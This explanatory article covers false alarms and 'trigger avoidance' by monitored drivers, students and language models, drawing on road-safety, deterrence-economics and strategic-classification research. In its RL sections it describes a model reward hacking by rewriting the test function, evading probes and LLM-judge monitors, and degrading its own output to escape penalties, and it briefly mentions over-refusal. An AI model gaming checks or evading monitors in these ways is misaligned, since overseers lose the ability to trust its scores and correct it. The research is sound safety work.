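# How monitored people and AI models respond to false alarms: avoiding the hazard or avoiding the trigger

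## What is the difference between avoiding a hazard and avoiding an alarm?

A former Amazon delivery driver in Alabama said the van's safety camera logged a distraction when the driver turned to check a mirror before changing lanes. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) includes this account and similar ones from other drivers, whose weekly scores, and in some cases bonuses, depended on what the cameras logged.

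A driver in this position can lower the count by driving more attentively or by checking the mirror less. Only driving more attentively makes the road safer, and checking the mirror less may well make it more dangerous, but the two look the same on the weekly score. The same choice comes up wherever a monitor's flags lead to penalties, as with software that checks students' essays for machine-written text, or a detector that marks down a language model in training when its answer looks like cheating. Relevant research comes from road safety, hospital care, computer security and machine learning, which use different terms for the same few ideas.

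The *hazard* is the harm or misconduct that the monitor is there to prevent. In the van, it is a driver who has stopped paying attention to the road. The *trigger* is the observable feature that makes the monitor fire, whether or not a hazard is present. In the Alabama driver's account, it was a face turned towards the mirror. Monitors fire on triggers because most hazards are hard to observe. A camera can record the direction of a face but not inattention, which is a state of mind. *Trigger avoidance* means changing one's behaviour so that the monitor fires less, without reducing the hazard.

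### Two ways to count false alarms

A false alarm is a flag on harmless conduct. Two different numbers describe how common false alarms are, and people often confuse them. The *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The *share of alarms that are false* is the fraction of flags that are wrong. A monitor can have a low false-alarm rate even when a very high share of its alarms are false.

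Suppose 100 of 10,000 van trips are dangerous. The camera flags 90% of the dangerous trips (its *hit rate*) and 5% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Camera fires | Camera stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous trip (100) | Hit: 90 | Miss: 10 |
| Harmless trip (9,900) | False alarm: 495 | Correct silence: 9,405 |

The camera fires on 585 trips, and 495 of those were harmless. About 85% of the alarms are false, although the camera errs on only one harmless trip in twenty. The reason is that harmless trips outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a very small one. If p is the fraction of trips that are dangerous, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

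share of alarms that are false = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ph].

In a worse fleet, where 1,000 of the 10,000 trips are dangerous, the same camera gives 900 hits and 450 false alarms. The share of alarms that are false drops to a third.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare a hazard is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that scans computer logs for break-ins, using the example of a small installation with a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. He calculated that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate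 of about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms were real. Lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% only reduced the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%, so with hazards this rare, that share depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, likewise argued that because car collisions are so infrequent, even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms per harmless mile will give mostly false warnings.

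A driver who never drives dangerously still sets off a false alarm from the imaginary camera on one trip in twenty. If the whole fleet halved its dangerous trips, from 100 to 50, the number of alarms would fall by only about 7%, from 585 to about 543. Drivers who expected their scores to reflect the effort would see hardly any difference.

The pattern of the errors, which neither number measures, may matter more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score language models' answers, adopts a distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer was right, and not on the question or anything else about the answer. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or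 a keyword. A model can learn to provoke or avoid systematic errors, but it cannot learn to avoid random ones.

If the van's camera flags a random 5% of harmless trips, the driver can reduce alarms only by driving more safely. If it instead flags the 5% that include a long look in the mirror, the driver can also reduce alarms by avoiding long looks. The false-alarm rate and the share of alarms that are false are the same in both cases.

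The counts also leave out who is affected by a false alarm. It may cost a driver part of a bonus, or it may just take a reviewer a minute to watch the harmless footage and delete the record. Only losing the bonus gives the driver a reason to change anything.

### Who hears the alarm, and what they can do about it

Much of the research on false alarms concerns people who did not cause them. For example, when a patient rolls over in bed and a sensor slips, a nurse has to decide whether to come. The nurse is a *responder*, a person who hears an alarm and must act on it. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites studies in which 80% to 99% of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant (a share of alarms, not a false-alarm rate), and links the excess to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding. The open question is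 whether a responder still believes the alarm.

A *monitored agent* is the person or model whose own conduct sets off the alarm. Whether the agent trusts the alarm matters less in this case. A student may be certain that a text detector is worthless and still rewrite an essay to get past it, because a flag has consequences even when it is wrong.

The van driver both hears alarms and is monitored. According to Vice, the camera sometimes played a spoken warning in the cab, and it also uploaded the event to a system that fed the driver's weekly score. A driver can learn to ignore the warning while still adjusting to the score, so evidence that drivers ignore an alert does not show whether they have stopped responding to the monitoring. A language model in training is monitored but hears no alarm. The training procedure lowers its score and changes the model accordingly.

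Monitored agents can react in roughly four ways:

- They can become safer, which is what the monitor is for.
- They can avoid the trigger.
- They can ignore or disable the monitor, as some of the Amazon drivers did by putting stickers over the lens.
- They can avoid the activity altogether. A driver might leave the job, and a student might stop writing in the style that attracts flags or drop the course. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is *over-refusal*, in which the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

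Three of the four reactions reduce the number of recorded alarms, and so does the disabling half of the fourth. A falling alarm count is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become safer. To tell the reactions apart, a researcher needs a measure of the hazard that does not come from the monitor, such as the number of crashes or a separate check of whether the model solved the problem.

Trigger avoidance covers two kinds of conduct. A driver who stops checking the mirror to avoid being flagged moves harmless trips from the table's false-alarm cell to its correct-silence cell. A driver who keeps reading a phone but holds it out of the camera's view moves dangerous trips from hit to miss. False alarms give drivers a reason to stop checking the mirror, but a penalty and a blind spot are enough to tempt a driver to hide the phone, even if the camera never raises a false alarm. The two may be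 connected, because a driver who learns what the camera reacts to in order to escape unfair flags then knows how to escape fair ones.

### Terms from the training of language models

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. The model being trained is called the *policy*. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. The *reward* is the number that each response earns. In this experiment, code earned 3.0 for passing a set of tests and 0.5 for compiling.

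*Reinforcement learning* draws responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Wong and colleagues drew a group of 16 responses to each problem, subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

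The model could pass the programming task without solving it by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It is the hazard in most of the experiments on language models.

To discourage it, the researchers added a monitor and a *penalty*, a deduction from the reward whenever the monitor fires. They tried two kinds of monitor. A *probe* is a small classifier that computes a score from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing a response. An *LLM judge* is a second language model that reads the response and rates it, here from 0 to 10. The judge's trigger is something in the text, such as a suspicious line of code, whereas the probe's trigger is a pattern in the activations, which the model can in principle change without changing the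 text.

Suppose four responses to one problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first two are honest solutions. The monitor wrongly flags one of them, and the penalty reduces its reward to 0. The group average is now 0.25, and training pushes the flagged solution down as hard as the two failures. The algorithm receives only a number for each response, not the reason for it, so whatever distinguished the flagged solution from the other honest one, even long comments, becomes slightly less probable. These small pushes have no consistent direction if the monitor's errors are random, but if it tends to flag long comments, the pushes against them add up.

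Wong and colleagues set both monitors to flag about 5% of the harmless examples in a validation set, the same false-alarm rate as the van camera above. But the share of alarms that are false changes during training, because the model's behavior determines how common the hazard is. Before the model finds the loophole, nearly every flag falls on honest work. Once most of its responses are hacks, most flags from a monitor that still catches them will be correct. Under certain set-ups, some runs ended in a third state, which resembles the driver who avoids trouble by no longer doing the job. The model's responses became so degraded that it solved problems at less than half its original rate, and the researchers counted this as a way of hacking the monitor.

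Training of this kind often includes one more force, a pull back towards the starting model. Its technical name is *KL regularisation*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In Lambert's formulation the quantity to maximise is

reward − λ · KL(P‖Q), with KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the model in training, Q the starting model, x runs over possible responses, and λ sets the strength of the pull. A response that the starting model would give once in a thousand tries, and that the trained model gives every second time, adds 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1, to the sum. A response that has gone from a quarter of the time to half the time adds only 0.35. The pull is strong against behaviour that is new to the model and weak against behaviour it already showed often. It should therefore hold back an exotic cheat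 better than an evasion built from ordinary habits, such as a reassuring comment beside the code.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a higher KL weight suppressed reward hacking, but largely by preventing the model from changing in useful ways as well. The model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

In research on alarms, "positive" means that the monitor fired, so a false positive is a false alarm. Wong and colleagues use the term this way for correct attempts that their monitor flagged. In research on answer checkers, "positive" means that the checker accepted the answer, so a false positive is the opposite mistake. Gupta and Joshi define it as a reward for an incorrect response. Both usages occur in work on training language models to write code.

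| What happened | Name in alarm research | Name in answer-checker research |
|---|---|---|
| The system marks down harmless or correct work | False positive (false alarm) | False negative |
| The system lets misconduct or a wrong answer through | False negative (miss) | False positive |

Reading "false positive" as "false alarm" would reverse the findings of arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. In their experiments, a false positive was a wrong answer that the checker rewarded, and a false negative was a correct answer that it rejected, which is the counterpart of a false alarm. Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, while systematic false positives could stall it or ruin the model's performance.

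## When does a false alarm make avoiding the trigger pay?

A delivery driver who skips safety checks finishes the round sooner. Let *b* be what that saving is worth to the driver, and let *F* be what a flag from the van's camera costs the driver in lost bonus. The camera flags a careless round with probability *h*, the hit rate, and a careful round with probability *f*, the false-alarm rate. Careless driving then brings the driver b − hF on average, and careful driving brings −fF. Care pays better if

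b < (h − f)F.

The right-hand side depends on the difference between the two rates. If a camera flagged half of all rounds regardless of how people drove, no penalty, however large, would give them a reason to drive carefully.

If b = 10, F = 50, h = 0.8 and f = 0.4, careful driving yields −20 and careless driving yields 10 − 40 = −30. Careful driving is better even though the camera flags two careful rounds in five, and it stays better until f reaches 0.6. So the incentive to drive carefully can remain despite many false alarms, as long as the driver has only these two options. But the careful driver loses an average of 20 a round to false alarms, and so has good reason to look for a third option. One is to quit, if the job before these losses is worth less than 20 a round more than the alternative.

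### A false alarm weakens deterrence as much as a miss

The economist Ivan Png derived the condition in 1986 for law enforcement, where a false alarm corresponds to a wrongful conviction and a miss to a wrongful acquittal. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, illustrate Png's result with a court that convicts half of all offenders and fines them $50. Crime costs an offender $25 on average, so anyone who stands to gain more than $25 will offend. If the court also convicts 10% of innocent people, an innocent person pays $5 on average, and the threshold falls to $20. The threshold would fall by the same amount if the court convicted no innocent people but only 40% of offenders.

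Sarel (2020) points out in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?* that this symmetry holds only if the innocent and the guilty receive the same penalty. In general, being careful is worthwhile if b is less than h times the penalty for the careless minus f times the penalty for the careful. Sarel found that US defendants whom courts later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants, which reduces the effect of wrongful convictions on deterrence. In the van example, a manager who reviewed the footage and halved the penalty for each false alarm would cut the careful driver's loss from 20 to 10 without changing how often the camera fired.

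Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. In the basic version, each student had 10 euros and chose whether to steal another 10 from an anonymous partner. A thief who got caught paid a 10-euro fine but kept the stolen money. The students knew the probability of each kind of error before they chose.

In the first study, 48 students faced every condition in turn. With no errors, a student who stole broke even, and 29% stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief still paid, as in the condition without errors, but half of the honest students had to pay too, 86.5% stole. When both error rates were 25%, 77% stole. All three sets of errors reduced h − f from 1 to 0.5, which made theft worth 5 euros more than honesty on average, and their effects were similar in size. The formula does not explain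 why some students still stayed honest.

In the second study, 144 students each made one decision. 75% stole when half of the thieves escaped, and 92% stole when half of the honest students were fined. Wrongful fines now looked clearly worse for deterrence than missed thieves. Rizzolli and Stanca favour an explanation based on how much money the student had left. A student who starts with 10 euros and pays a wrongful fine ends up with nothing, and most people mind losing their last 10 euros more than missing out on a second 10.

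To check this, they changed the starting sums. Of the students who began with 20 euros, and so would still have 10 after a wrongful fine, 78% stole. Of those who began with nothing and faced a court that missed half the thieves, 94% stole. Once the amounts at stake were comparable in this sense, the kind of error made no detectable difference. If the result carries over to monitoring at work, false alarms should do the most harm where the penalty takes a large part of what the agent has.

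The experiment supports the basic condition but doesn't test any others. Its errors occurred at random, and the students could do nothing about them except steal.

### Not every false alarm changes the incentive

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, a working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 2006, disputed Png's result for an important class of errors, mistakes about identity. A police officer who misreads a number plate and fines the wrong owner makes a mistake about identity, while a speed gun that overstates a car's speed causes a mistake about the act. Owners run the risk of a misread plate whether or not they speed. If that risk costs them eF on average, speeding costs hF + eF and driving legally costs eF, so the difference is hF, the same as it would be without the error.

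Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, a 10% risk of conviction for someone else's crime lowers the real offender's chance of conviction from 50% to 40%, and the threshold drops to $20 again. Lando had considered a similar objection, that the police stop looking once they have a conviction, and judged the effect small. Even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, and the police would otherwise have found the real offender in 30% of those cases, the expected penalty would change by only about 3 percentage points.

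The two sides disagree about how often a wrongful conviction replaces a correct one. For an automatic monitor, Garoupa and Rizzolli's assumption seems more natural. If a camera records a phone call and the software assigns it to the wrong driver, the driver who made the call almost certainly escapes. But most false alarms that drivers and students complain about are mistakes about the act, where nobody was on the phone or cheated. For those, Lando accepted Png's result as long as the choice is all or nothing.

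Lando's other qualification was that most choices are a matter of degree. A driver who fears an inaccurate speed gun, for example, can drive well below the limit. Drawing on earlier work in law and economics, Lando argued that moderate measurement error tends to make people more careful than the rule requires, because a little extra care greatly reduces the risk of a penalty. People give up only when the measurement is so noisy that extra care hardly affects it.

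Suppose the van driver can take exaggerated care, which reduces the payoff by 8 but lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.1. The total payoff is then −8 − 5 = −13, which is better than the −20 from ordinary care. Here the false alarms make the driver safer because the trigger closely tracks the hazard. Measured speed is nearly the same as actual speed, and the obvious way to lower the reading is to slow down.

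### Adding a way around the trigger

The direction of a driver's face is much less closely tied to the hazard. Suppose the driver notices that the camera reacts to turned heads and learns to keep their head still, and that the effort and discomfort count as a loss of 5. The false-alarm rate falls from 0.4 to 0.05, but the hit rate falls from 0.8 to 0.1 because the camera now misses the driver when they read a phone with a lowered gaze and a still head.

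| | No avoidance | With avoidance (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | −0.4 × 50 = −20 | −5 − 0.05 × 50 = −7.5 |
| Careless driving | 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −30 | 10 − 5 − 0.1 × 50 = 0 |

Careless driving with avoidance is now the best of the four options. Avoidance is worth 12.5 to a careful driver and 30 to a careless one. A driver may start avoiding the trigger only to escape unfair flags, but once the head is still, carelessness adds only 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 in penalties and saves 10. Flags fall from 40% of rounds to 10% even though the driving has become worse.

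If the camera's errors are random, keeping the head still achieves nothing, so the driver scores −20 for careful driving and −30 for careless driving. Careful driving would still score better if random false alarms occurred on 55% of careful rounds, at −27.5 against −30. If the driver can instead avoid alarms by keeping their head still, and false alarms occur on only 10% of careful rounds, plain careful driving yields −5 and careless driving with avoidance yields 0. This second camera has a worse effect on behaviour despite raising far fewer false alarms, because its errors are predictable.

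Avoiding the trigger doesn't weaken deterrence if it removes only the false alarms. Suppose the driver replaces long looks in the mirror with several short ones, which don't trigger the camera, and the camera still catches 80% of careless rounds. Careful driving then yields −7.5 and careless driving −30, a wider margin than before. Avoidance becomes a problem when the behavior that prevents false alarms also hides real violations, or when it is itself dangerous, as when a driver stops checking the mirror.

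The false alarms matter because they make honest care expensive. Suppose avoidance costs 8 instead of 5. With no false alarms at all, a careful driver loses nothing, while careless driving with avoidance yields 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, so the driver has no reason to bother. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4, plain care costs 20 and care with avoidance costs 10.5, and that same −3 becomes the best offer available. In general, careless driving with avoidance beats plain care if

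b + fF > c + h′F,

where c is the cost of avoidance and h′ is the hit rate that remains after it. An expected loss of one euro from false alarms tempts the driver exactly as much as an extra euro gained from carelessness.

If avoiding the trigger takes little effort and hides nearly everything, this inequality can hold even when f is zero. All the figures here are invented and show only that the reversal can happen. Whether it does depends mainly on c and h′, which monitor operators rarely measure.

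### Effort moves towards what the monitor measures

People can shift effort away from avoiding the hazard even when they aren't trying to hide anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to focus on the narrow skills tested. In the model, this neglect is an ordinary response to pay, because a bonus for one task makes the others relatively less rewarding.

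In their simplest case the worker's tasks do not compete for effort, and the employer measures each with some random error. The best bonus per unit of measured output is

α = B′ / (1 + r · C″ · σ²),

where B′ is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the worker's aversion to risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Random error calls for a weaker incentive, because a cautious worker wants compensation for being at the mercy of luck. As long as the variance is finite and the work has some value, though, the best bonus never falls to zero.

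A competing task that the employer cannot measure changes the numerator to

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of extra effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of extra effort on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that a worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the worker drops one unit for each unit gained, and both are equally valuable, the numerator is zero. The best bonus is then zero, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly. In the van, a camera may score without error how steadily the driver faces forward and still reduce safety, if the driver improves the score only by spending less time checking the mirrors.

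Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result about a building contractor. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and attentive to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without that attention, and the contractor finds an hour of either kind of effort equally tiring. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the effort towards punctuality, so a fixed fee is best. They assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without any bonus, which fits a driver who would check the mirrors anyway better than an agent who would do nothing without a bonus.

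### When does changing the trigger also change the hazard?

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name *strategic classification*, in which an organisation announces a rule for sorting people and the people then change the features the rule uses. Much of the early work treated all such changes as manipulation, but later work separates two kinds. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) defines *improvement* as changing both a person's true quality and the observed feature, and *gaming* as changing only the observed feature. Trigger avoidance is gaming in this sense, even when it is harmless, as when a careful driver only wants to stop the unfair flags.

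Gaming often takes less effort than improvement, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, showed why people need not always choose it. In their example, a teacher sees a student's test score and homework score but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score only, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score only.

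On each piece of work alone, dishonesty raises the score faster than studying does. But matching the effect of one hour of study on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in such a case the teacher can always weight the two scores so that the student does best by spending all the available time studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes, and the student would not study at all under any grading rule in which higher scores never lower the grade.

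The comparison suggests why a monitor with a single trigger is easy to get around. If a camera tracks only the head, a driver can avoid alarms by holding their head still. If careful driving improves several measurements, and each needs its own trick, performing all the tricks may take more effort than driving carefully. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each action contributes to each score and that the agent calculates perfectly. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for a fleet manager and a tired driver.

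The political scientist Virginia Eubanks examined a tool that child-welfare officials used to assess risk, which counted a family's past use of public services such as food stamps. She argued that the tool could lead families to avoid those services for fear of a high score. This does not look like gaming, but a family that did it would be avoiding the trigger. It would lose the help those services provide, and its children would be no safer.

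Whether a particular trigger produces improvement or gaming depends on cause and effect. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond to the rule will improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, applicants who respond will gain a longer list of contributions and no skill. The same data on past applicants could fit either story. Miller and colleagues measure the effect of a rule by the average change in true quality after everyone has adapted to it:

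improvement = E[quality after adapting] − E[quality before].

Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a symptom of the hazard can still bring improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause, so a designer can't rely on simply restricting the rule to causes. For example, a lowered face is a symptom of reading a phone. A driver with nowhere to put the phone except the lap may find it easiest to keep the face up by putting the phone away, whereas a phone holder at eye level lets the driver keep reading with a raised face. The two vans have the same camera and trigger, and differ only in how hard it is to avoid the trigger while still using the phone.

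Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that bring about improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which. A monitor's scores alone are not enough to work that out. Current research tries to avoid having to induce perfect behaviour. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), for instance, aims to classify people who can both game the classifier and improve, approving as many good loans and as few bad ones as possible.

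### What the model leaves out

The driver in the example already knows h, f and the burden of avoidance. Real drivers have to learn them, and false alarms may help. A flag during a phone call could be a response to the phone, the lowered face or the moving hand, while a flag during a mirror check has fewer possible triggers. Other people's penalties are a poorer guide. Rizzolli and Stanca report that the economist Isaac Ehrlich suggested in 1982 that onlookers may mistake wrongful convictions for correct ones and conclude that the authorities catch more offenders than they do. False alarms could then strengthen deterrence, at least among people who have not yet had one themselves.

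A language model in training does not compare rewards in advance, and an easy way around the monitor has no effect until the model happens to produce it.

The formula also treats a wrongful penalty like any other loss. Rizzolli and Stanca expected people who obey a rule because they think it is right to lose some of that motivation when the authorities punished them even though they had obeyed. They found no sign of this in their experiments, but the students learned the outcomes only at the end, and no classmate saw who had paid a fine. Public shame might make a difference, because good behaviour protects people from it less when the authorities also punish the innocent.

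The size of the penalty may depend on how reliable the alarms are. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, argues that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful, because fewer of the people who have one are guilty, proportionally. If everyone at a depot knows that most camera flags are false, a flag does little harm to a driver's reputation, and the penalty F shrinks to the lost bonus. The share of alarms that are false then affects deterrence, even though it isn't in the basic condition.

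Finally, *b* leaves out any harm the hazard does to the agent. A careless driver may be hurt in a crash. If that risk counts as a loss of 8 a round, careless driving with avoidance yields −8 instead of 0, and careful driving with avoidance becomes the best choice at −7.5. The driver then stays off the phone but still keeps their head rigid for the camera. A model that cheats on a programming task has no such loss, and neither does a driver whose carelessness endangers only pedestrians.

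## What do people do when most of the alarms they hear are false?

People who have often heard an alarm go off for nothing tend to answer it late or not at all. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*, after the fable in which villagers stop answering a shepherd boy's shouts. Shlomo Breznitz titled his 1984 book on false alarms *Cry Wolf*.

The villagers are responders. A false alarm costs them a walk up the hill, and nothing in their own conduct makes the boy shout more or less. They can only decide whether to go. Suppose a fraction q of the alarms is real, answering a false one costs C, and ignoring a real one costs L. Answering is then worthwhile if

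qL > (1 − q)C.

If one alarm in ten is real, the villagers should go whenever losing the sheep would be more than nine times as bad as a wasted walk.

The fraction q is the share of alarms that are true. If wolves become rarer, q falls and the villagers have less reason to come, even if the boy is no more careless than before. In the basic condition, by contrast, the van driver has just as much reason to drive carefully when the rest of the fleet becomes safer.

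### Do people answer as many alarms as are real?

By this rule, a responder who cannot tell one alarm from another should answer all of them or none. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that few people do this. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same fraction of alarms as were real, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

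Matching is a poor strategy if both mistakes are equally bad. When a quarter of the alarms are real, a student who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. A student who answers a random quarter of them is right only 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, a dissertation on the same experiment, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on how often students answered.

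*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) gives reason to doubt that matching is as common as averages suggest. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers as faulty, and the students had five seconds to send each one back or let it pass, while doing mental arithmetic on another part of the screen. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so sending back flagged containers was worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms were real.

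For every student, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, so 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real, depending on the group. The students made 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw the true figures.

By the last block of the experiment, students in the group where 10% of alarms were real answered about 16% of all their alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of theirs. The false-alarm rate was 40% throughout, so it cannot explain the difference. The students were reacting to the share of alarms that were false.

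In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were real, average response rates rose with the share of real alarms, much as matching would predict. But of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered only some, and three answered practically all of them. Those with a mixed strategy often answered more than matching would predict, for example 66% when half of the alarms were real. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were uneasy about ignoring every alarm, so they compromised. Ignoring alarms had a benefit, since students in these three groups got more of the arithmetic done.

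In this first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. In a second experiment, students could look at the data behind each alarm, though this left less time for another task, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small when checking took more work, but not when students were given a further task. People may therefore ignore alarms mainly when they have no other information or are too busy to use it.

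### What happens when the alarm is silent

A responder also has to decide what to do when no alarm sounds. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, separated the two decisions in papers from 2001 and 2004. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is leaving things alone while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance and missed hazards only reliance, because false alarms make an alarm less informative and missed hazards do the same to silence.

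Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half the 30-second trials, the needle left its permitted range, and the student had to press a key as soon as possible. A quarter of the students had no help. The others had a recorded voice that announced failures, and the researchers told them what kind of mistakes to expect from it.

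| Type of aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time when a failure occurred and the alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (all failures) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid reacted to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long, and were slower even than students with no aid, although 40 of their 72 alarms were real. They went along with 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones, so they must often have treated the voice as a prompt to check the gauge before they answered.

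False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, which was less expected. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the voice was silent. Yet in the seconds before any alarm or failure, they controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking it. One of several explanations Dixon and colleagues offer is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so false alarms damage confidence in the device as a whole. The experiment had about eight students in each group, too few to establish whether false alarms disrupted the joystick task more than misses did.

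*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in laboratory tests with road scenes. An early warning sound helped people locate hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when it was only 80% reliable. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings gave no benefit at any level of reliability. That experiment also changed how often hazards appeared, so false alarms may not fully explain the difference.

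### Air traffic controllers

The students in these experiments had little at stake and about an hour's experience with the alarm. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect among professional air traffic controllers. Controllers see a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. The researchers used radar tracks surrounding 497 alerts at five US facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long that took.

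Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to leave a true alert unanswered and no slower to act on one. Aircraft at those facilities also didn't come too close together more often.

Wickens and colleagues conclude that there was no cry-wolf effect, but they also found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared. A controller who spots a conflict on the radar screen will respond in time whether or not they trust the alert. The study is therefore good evidence that the false alerts did not make the controllers' work less safe, but weaker evidence that the controllers still believed the alerts. Five facilities is also a small sample for this kind of comparison. The result is consistent with Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, in which people who could check for themselves mostly stopped ignoring alarms.

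Other estimates of the share of unhelpful alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put it at 62% for conflict alerts in en-route control and 91% for warnings that an aircraft is too low. They based these figures partly on how often and when controllers responded. That is a reasonable way to estimate how many alerts are a nuisance, but it means the figures cannot also be used to test whether controllers ignore alerts that matter. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system and judged 313 of them false. A finding from facilities where about half of the alerts were true may not apply to such a system.

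### What counts as a false alarm in a hospital?

The usual estimate that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant covers two kinds of alarm. A false alarm may sound because the oxygen sensor has slipped off the patient's finger and is giving a wrong reading. An alarm is clinically insignificant if the reading is right but nobody needs to do anything, such as when the patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers. Researchers often call both kinds *nonactionable*.

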